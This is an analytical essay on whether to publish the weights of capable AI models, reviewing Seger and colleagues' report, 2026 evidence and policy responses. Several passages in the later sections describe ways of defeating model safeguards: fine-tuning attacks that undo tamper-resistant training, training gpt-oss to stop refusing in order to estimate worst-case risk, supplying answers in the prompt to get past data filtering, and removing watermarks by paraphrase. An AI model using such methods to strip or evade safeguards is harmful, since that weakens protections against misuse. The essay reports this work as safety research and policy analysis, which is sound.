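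These critics want much the same thing as Seger, whose own rule is to start from the hypothesis that AI will have no effect. Testing that hypothesis requires knowing what would happen without AI. By this standard, the report is weak on existing models because it mostly lists what they can do. But its main claim is about future models, so a lack of harm in 2023 doesn't refute it.

Her rule also works better for research than for deciding whether to publish. A researcher who wrongly assumes that AI has no effect can correct the mistake later, but a developer can't undo the release of a dangerous model. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by a US government agency, warns that proof of a model's danger might arrive only after its developer has released it.

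NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions. Open models must pose more of the risk than closed ones, large foundation models must pose more of it than other technology, and future open models must add to the risk from existing ones. The last condition is sensible for rules about new releases, but if each model is only slightly more dangerous than the one before, no single release adds much risk, however dangerous the models eventually become. NTIA partly anticipates this problem, and says that the existence of unsafe models doesn't make it wise to distribute another.

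The critics' position is consistent with the agreement Seger reported from her workshops, where opposing groups accepted that some future model might be too risky to open-source. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also describes the conflict between the two camps as receding, but Seger is one of its many co-authors, so it isn't independent confirmation. NTIA's consultation is a better test, because anyone could respond and 332 did. The agency concluded that the evidence at the time didn't justify restrictions on open weights, but also didn't rule out a need for them later.

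### Evidence from 2026

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the kind of experiment that 1a3orn had found missing. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory using either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the other group completed the core set of tasks, and the difference was not statistically significant. But these percentages represent only about four and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. It also tested models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones are now available.

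There is now evidence that cyberattackers use open models. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. So open models have probably added some risk, but not yet the extreme risk Seger had in mind. Attackers also have other options, such as the resold access.

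Developers' own classifications suggest her forecast about capabilities was roughly right. Her report was mainly about models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, which Anthropic's safety policy places at level 3. Anthropic first applied its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution. Its September 2026 system card treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching the threshold for helping people make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

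### What a lag of months means

These are closed models, but open ones are not far behind. The research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used general benchmark scores to calculate that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

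At this pace, a company that keeps the weights of the world's best model private delays open access to an equally good model by three to seven months, until someone else publishes one. A developer further behind would delay it by even less. If Kimi's developer had kept its weights private, people would have waited about three months for Ergo to catch up, or less if another open model came in between. If the same lags apply to biology, an open model as capable as Claude Opus 5.5 should appear between December 2026 and April 2027. That is a rough guess, since general benchmarks are a poor measure of a model's ability to help make weapons.

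Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers deciding whether to withhold their work should ignore the likelihood that someone else will publish the same thing, and should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If every developer withheld models above a certain level of danger, the delay could last much longer than seven months. But such a rule would have to cover Chinese companies, which publish the best open models.

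A short delay can still be useful if defenders can act in time. NTIA recommended that the US government track how far open models lag behind closed ones, because closed models show it what open ones will soon be able to do. A few months is long enough to patch a lot of software, but probably not to develop a vaccine and give it to everyone who needs it.

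## Can other kinds of access deliver the benefits of open release?

Most of the open-sourcing report is about benefits. Seger and colleagues ask developers to say what they hope to achieve by publishing a model, and to look for a less risky way to do it. The aims they consider are letting outsiders evaluate models, speeding up progress, and spreading control over AI. Seger told Filan on AXRP that open-sourcing is hard to give up because it serves all of these aims at once, whereas the substitutes take money, organization and cooperation. She thinks the substitutes are worth the effort only when a model is dangerous enough.

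### Letting outsiders evaluate models

Outsiders can find many simple bugs, such as login faults and leaks of user data, just by using a product, and the developer can usually fix them easily. Openness adds a small benefit here because outsiders can submit fixes themselves. It helps much more with complex safety problems. Large models sometimes have unexpected abilities, some of which appear only after fine-tuning, so evaluators need to be able to change the weights. Seger told Filan that external evaluation probably benefits more from openness than the other two aims do.

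The report's alternatives to open release give evaluators different levels of access. Red teams, who attack a model to find its faults, can do a lot by sending prompts and reading the answers, as the Alignment Research Center did when it tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before its release. The attacks on KataGo also needed only this kind of access. Evaluators who need to fine-tune the model could get the weights through a gated download, but the weights could leak, as those of the first LLaMA model did. A research API would avoid this by keeping the weights on the developer's servers, but the developer might limit what data evaluators could train on or how much training they could do.

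Developers can also offer safety bounties, which reward members of the public for reporting new safety failures. OpenAI tried this with ChatGPT, offering a total of $20,000 in API credits. It received over 1,500 submissions, but they contained few problems that its red teams had not already found. The company did learn which attacks people tried most often. This was a small trial with little publicity, so larger bounties might find more.

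Outside scrutiny is less independent under all these methods than under open release. Anyone can examine an open model, including people the developer would not have invited, but a developer who chooses its auditors can choose friendly ones. Seger and colleagues therefore want governments to consider requiring audits of large and potentially dangerous models, with the results going to the public or a regulator.

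### Releasing a model in stages

Staged release is both a substitute for open-sourcing and a way to decide whether to do it. As Seger describes it, a developer offers a small version of the model through an API, watches how people use and misuse it, and then offers a larger one. If after months of this the models have shown no worrying new abilities and needed few restrictions, that favors publishing the weights. If the developer has to add more safety filters at every stage to prevent harm, the model isn't ready, because users could remove those filters once they had the weights.

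OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019, releasing four versions over about nine months. The largest was roughly 12 times the size of the smallest, and OpenAI released it last, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. But people could download every version, so OpenAI couldn't have taken one back. A developer that keeps the early stages behind an API can still withdraw the model.

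Staged release doesn't show everything that people would do with the weights, as Seger acknowledged. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which Seger co-wrote, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) discuss a stage in which people can fine-tune the model through an API. They expect that a developer would not want to restrict users' fine-tuning data at this stage, because it would want to see realistic misuse. That may expose misuse by careless users, but a patient criminal could wait for the weights instead of revealing his plans to the company.

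Staged release also delays the benefits and gives competitors time to win customers. Seger and colleagues note that a developer may be reluctant to stage its releases unless regulation requires all developers to do the same.

Casper and colleagues examine options between closed and open release that are more technical. A developer could publish part of a model and run the rest on its own servers, but attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden parts, and sending data back and forth is slow. The developer could also publish an encrypted model that only works on inputs the developer has encrypted. Current methods can do this for models with tens of millions of weights, but the largest language models have more than a trillion.

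### Three kinds of progress

The report separates progress in AI into integration, safety and capability.

Integration means finding new uses for a model and building it into products. Openness helps most here, because many people can experiment and companies can test a model thoroughly before relying on it. According to the report, open-source communities drove LoRA, a fine-tuning method that needs less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. That overstates their role, since Microsoft researchers introduced LoRA in 2021, but open models let many more people use it.

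Seger and colleagues suggest plugins and gated downloads as substitutes for open release. Plugins connect a model to other services, and the model's developer can review them first. Gated downloads would give the weights to companies that pass an identity check, and each copy could carry a unique fingerprint to help trace leaks. People would lose the freedom to try an idea without asking permission, though this may matter less for ordinary products than for unusual ones. Seger and colleagues' example of integrating a model into a product is the language-learning app Duolingo, which built a tutor on a closed OpenAI model.

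According to the report, openness will probably contribute less to making the most advanced models more capable, because few groups outside the leading companies have enough computing power, data and skilled staff. The report cites a projection that the computing cost of training a new foundation model would rise to between $1 billion and $10 billion. Developers could instead collaborate with selected partners. But people disagree about whether faster progress of this kind is good, so losing some of it isn't clearly bad.

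The report's case for substitutes is most contested on safety progress. Researchers who design tests of a model's behavior can often manage with an ordinary API, but those who work on alignment usually need to fine-tune the model. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model works internally, need to see and change its weights and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. The report acknowledges that outside researchers often lack sufficient access to the best models, and proposes research APIs, which it says are "not yet fully realized". It also suggests two measures that companies could take whether or not they publish their models: large prizes for safety breakthroughs, and agreements to spend a fixed share of their profits or research time on safety.

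### Does safety research need open weights?

Seger told Filan that the substitutes could probably preserve "the vast majority" of the benefit for AI safety. She reasoned that most safety research on the largest models takes so much computing power that it has to happen in well-funded institutions anyway. She also thought a lack of access to large models wasn't holding back interpretability, since researchers were still struggling to understand small ones.

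Filan partly agreed, saying that someone trying to understand a neural network completely should start with a small one. But he pointed out that other researchers want to know what changes as models grow, such as whether larger models represent different things, and whether interpretability could predict these changes. They can't learn this by studying a small model. He also returned to the convenience of having the weights locally, which makes work like the attacks on KataGo much quicker.

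But he didn't think every researcher needed everything. Colleagues had told him it would be useful to have just the activations from a model's final layer, or certain gradients (numbers that show how changing the weights would change the output). He doubted that sharing these would create all the risks of open-sourcing.

Seger's claim about interpretability was reasonable in 2023, but it soon became outdated. In May 2024, Anthropic researchers identified millions of features, or patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, inside Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. In 2025 they traced some of the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku produces its answers. They had access because they worked for Anthropic. Outsiders got a similar opportunity when the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025. Casper and colleagues say this release enabled independent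 safety research on a model near the frontier. They cite several examples, including work by the interpretability company Goodfire, which found features in the full R1 model of 671 billion weights.

This supports Filan's view that access to large models matters, but it doesn't show that everyone needs access. DeepSeek could have given Goodfire the weights privately, but then Goodfire would have had to ask, and a closed developer can refuse. Seger's "vast majority" was also a guess, based partly on the fact that most research happened in rich institutions, which may itself have been partly a result of restricted access.

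### Who decides which researchers get access?

A developer with more requests for access than it can handle may favor people it knows, or research that helps it commercially. Even an honest developer can steer research by what it chooses to share. Seger and colleagues call this "independence by permissions", where academics do rigorous independent work but only on questions the developer's permissions let them study. Researchers may not know what to ask for, because they don't know what the developer knows about its model.

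The report gives an example of how limited information can weaken a study. Researchers who wanted to measure the effect of training models to follow instructions left out a comparison between OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT because they couldn't tell whether this training was the only difference between the two models. The API gave them the models' answers but not the training history they needed to interpret those answers.

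Seger proposes that a body with members from several sectors decide who gets access, much as grant-making bodies decide who gets money for environmental research. The report suggests that the UK's AI taskforce could do this in Britain. Such a body could reduce favoritism, but it would need the power to make developers cooperate. It would still be a gatekeeper, and grant-making bodies sometimes reject unusual ideas that turn out to be good.

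Publishing the weights doesn't remove every obstacle either. Casper and colleagues note that some major developers of open models don't consistently promise not to take legal action against researchers who test their safeguards in good faith.

### Spreading control

Open-sourcing a model gives outside developers more control over how people adapt and use it. According to the report, it does much less to spread control over the most advanced research, since few groups have the resources to do it, and it does the least to give the general public a say in decisions about AI. Open-sourcing can even strengthen the original developer. Meta, for example, can build outsiders' improvements to Llama into its own products and hire people who already know its tools.

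The report's main substitutes are regulation and deliberative processes that companies and governments can use to consult the public. It also proposes changing how companies are run. A company could become a public benefit corporation, which has clearer legal standing to put public benefit ahead of shareholders' profits. It could go further and give a trust a "golden share" that outvotes all the others. The trust's governing committee would be a representative sample of the public. Or the company could have a randomly selected group of citizens choose the members of an oversight board.

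These substitutes could give ordinary people influence that downloading a model never would, but they don't replace what openness gives developers. A small company that has downloaded a model can keep using it if the original developer raises its prices, changes its rules or goes bankrupt, and a seat on an oversight board doesn't offer that protection. The substitutes also depend on a company giving up power voluntarily or a government forcing it to, while anyone with the weights can act immediately. I think they preserve this independence from the original developer less well than any other benefit of open release.

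### Why not make open release safer?

Filan asked why the report looked for alternatives to open-sourcing instead of ways to make open-sourcing safer. Seger answered that the second question was "the harder question, technically more difficult". A developer can add a line of code that puts a hidden watermark on every image a model makes, but users can delete the line. Training the model on watermarked images would make the mark harder to remove, because users would have to retrain the model. Filan replied that people could still remove a watermark from text by having another model paraphrase it. Seger had also heard people discuss chips that would destroy themselves if someone tampered with a model's code. She said she lacked the technical background to judge such ideas, and that she preferred to open-source safely by going slowly, in stages.

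Seger later co-wrote a paper with Casper and colleagues that lists 16 open technical problems in making open models safer. They report that common changes to a model, such as fine-tuning or compressing it, can make current watermarks undetectable. They also discuss tamper-resistant training, which aims to preserve a model's safeguards when someone fine-tunes it. Developers of these methods often report that they withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples, but when other researchers attack them, the best methods last for only several hundred steps, each a small adjustment to the weights.

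O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to stop a model from learning dangerous information by filtering its training data. They flagged documents using a list of biological terms, and in some versions a small AI classifier then checked the flagged documents so that harmless ones could stay. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. Their strongest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training data. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and tested them on biology questions that are harmless themselves but related to weapons.

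The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on other subjects but much worse on these questions, and in one format they did no better than chance. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant biology text. That was over ten times as much as the other safeguards O'Brien and colleagues tested could withstand. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid one of those safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models.

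Filtering had a serious weakness, though, because the filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer when O'Brien and colleagues included it in the prompt. A person could exploit this by connecting a model to a search engine. Another safeguard, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, stopped models from using the supplied passage, but no combination of defenses survived both fine-tuning and supplying the information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who can find the information by searching may not gain much from the model. That's a fair point about simple facts, but less so about a capable model that could combine many papers into a plan.

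Each fine-tuning attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost around $100 at $3 per chip-hour. The experiment shows that filtering can defeat a cheap attack on a small model, which is a real improvement, but it doesn't show that filtering would stop a well-funded group. Filtering may also work less well against cyberattacks, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

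### Testing the worst case before release

OpenAI considered a much richer attacker before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open models, in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined a technically skilled group that could spend at least $1 million on computing but couldn't build such a model itself. They tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible.

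The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it almost never refused. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions. For cyberattacks, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions. They compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model at the "High" level could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

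In OpenAI's biology tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. In tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than a version of DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. The altered model still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The hacking training made little difference. Neither the altered model nor o3 could complete any of the simulated attacks on computer networks without hints.

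According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered model did not reach the High level. OpenAI also found that another open model already did about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Based on these findings, it released the weights.

This was a much better test than checking whether the published version refuses harmful requests, but it had limits. Wallace and colleagues didn't give the rival open models the same dangerous training, so they underestimated what people could already do with those models. They acknowledged that an attacker with more data or better tools might do better. OpenAI was also judging its own product against a threshold it had set.

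Their results on filtering were less encouraging than those of O'Brien and colleagues. OpenAI had filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the data from several biology sources, but gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar model without the same reduction, possibly because half the data was still enough to learn from. The two studies used different filters and very different models, so they don't establish how well filtering works on the most capable models.

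Few other developers have reported such work. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten widely downloaded families of language models released in 2025, each from a different organization. Six developers mentioned, at least briefly, selecting training data for safety. Only OpenAI reported testing what people could do by tampering with its model, gpt-oss, and no developer mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release. Some may have done these things without reporting them.

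### What became of the recommendations?

Seger and colleagues ended their report with five recommendations:

1. Developers and governments should accept that publishing certain models would be too dangerous, at least at first.
2. Developers should assess the risks rigorously before open-sourcing a model, including what people could do by fine-tuning it.
3. They should consider less risky alternatives.
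4. Developers, standards bodies and open-source communities should agree on detailed standards for releasing each component of a model.
5. Governments should oversee open models and enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough.

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss are a good example of the risk assessment that the report recommended, but such assessments are still not standard practice, and developers have not agreed on common standards for release.

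The EU has gone furthest toward government oversight. Its AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, exempt developers of open-source models from some requirements, including preparing technical documentation. These developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. A license like Llama 2's, which restricts very large companies, isn't open enough to qualify. The exemptions also don't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. This resembles Seger's approach of treating only the most capable models differently. However, computing power is a rough measure of danger, and the Act doesn't ban developers from publishing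 models above the threshold.

US federal policy has moved in nearly the opposite direction. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine certain models during the 30 days before their release, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). On August 4 the White House showed leading AI companies its plan for voluntary testing of closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026) that the plan exempts American open models. Xinhua's sources said open models might face review later if their abilities improved sharply. The White House had no plans to publish the details, according to Hess's *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026).

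Testing before release is most valuable for open models, because nobody can recall them, whereas a company can restrict or withdraw a closed model after release. Testing closed models first still makes some sense, because they are usually more capable and testing them gives early warning about open ones.

The exemption followed lobbying by technology companies. In late July, Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and others published an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open models, saying such restrictions would undermine competition and drive users to Chinese AI (Chow 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*).

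Stronger rules would also face practical and legal problems. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after a developer has published the weights, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Licensing, which Seger and colleagues listed as an option, could conflict with the US First Amendment's protection of free speech. Vagle (2026) says in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system either way.
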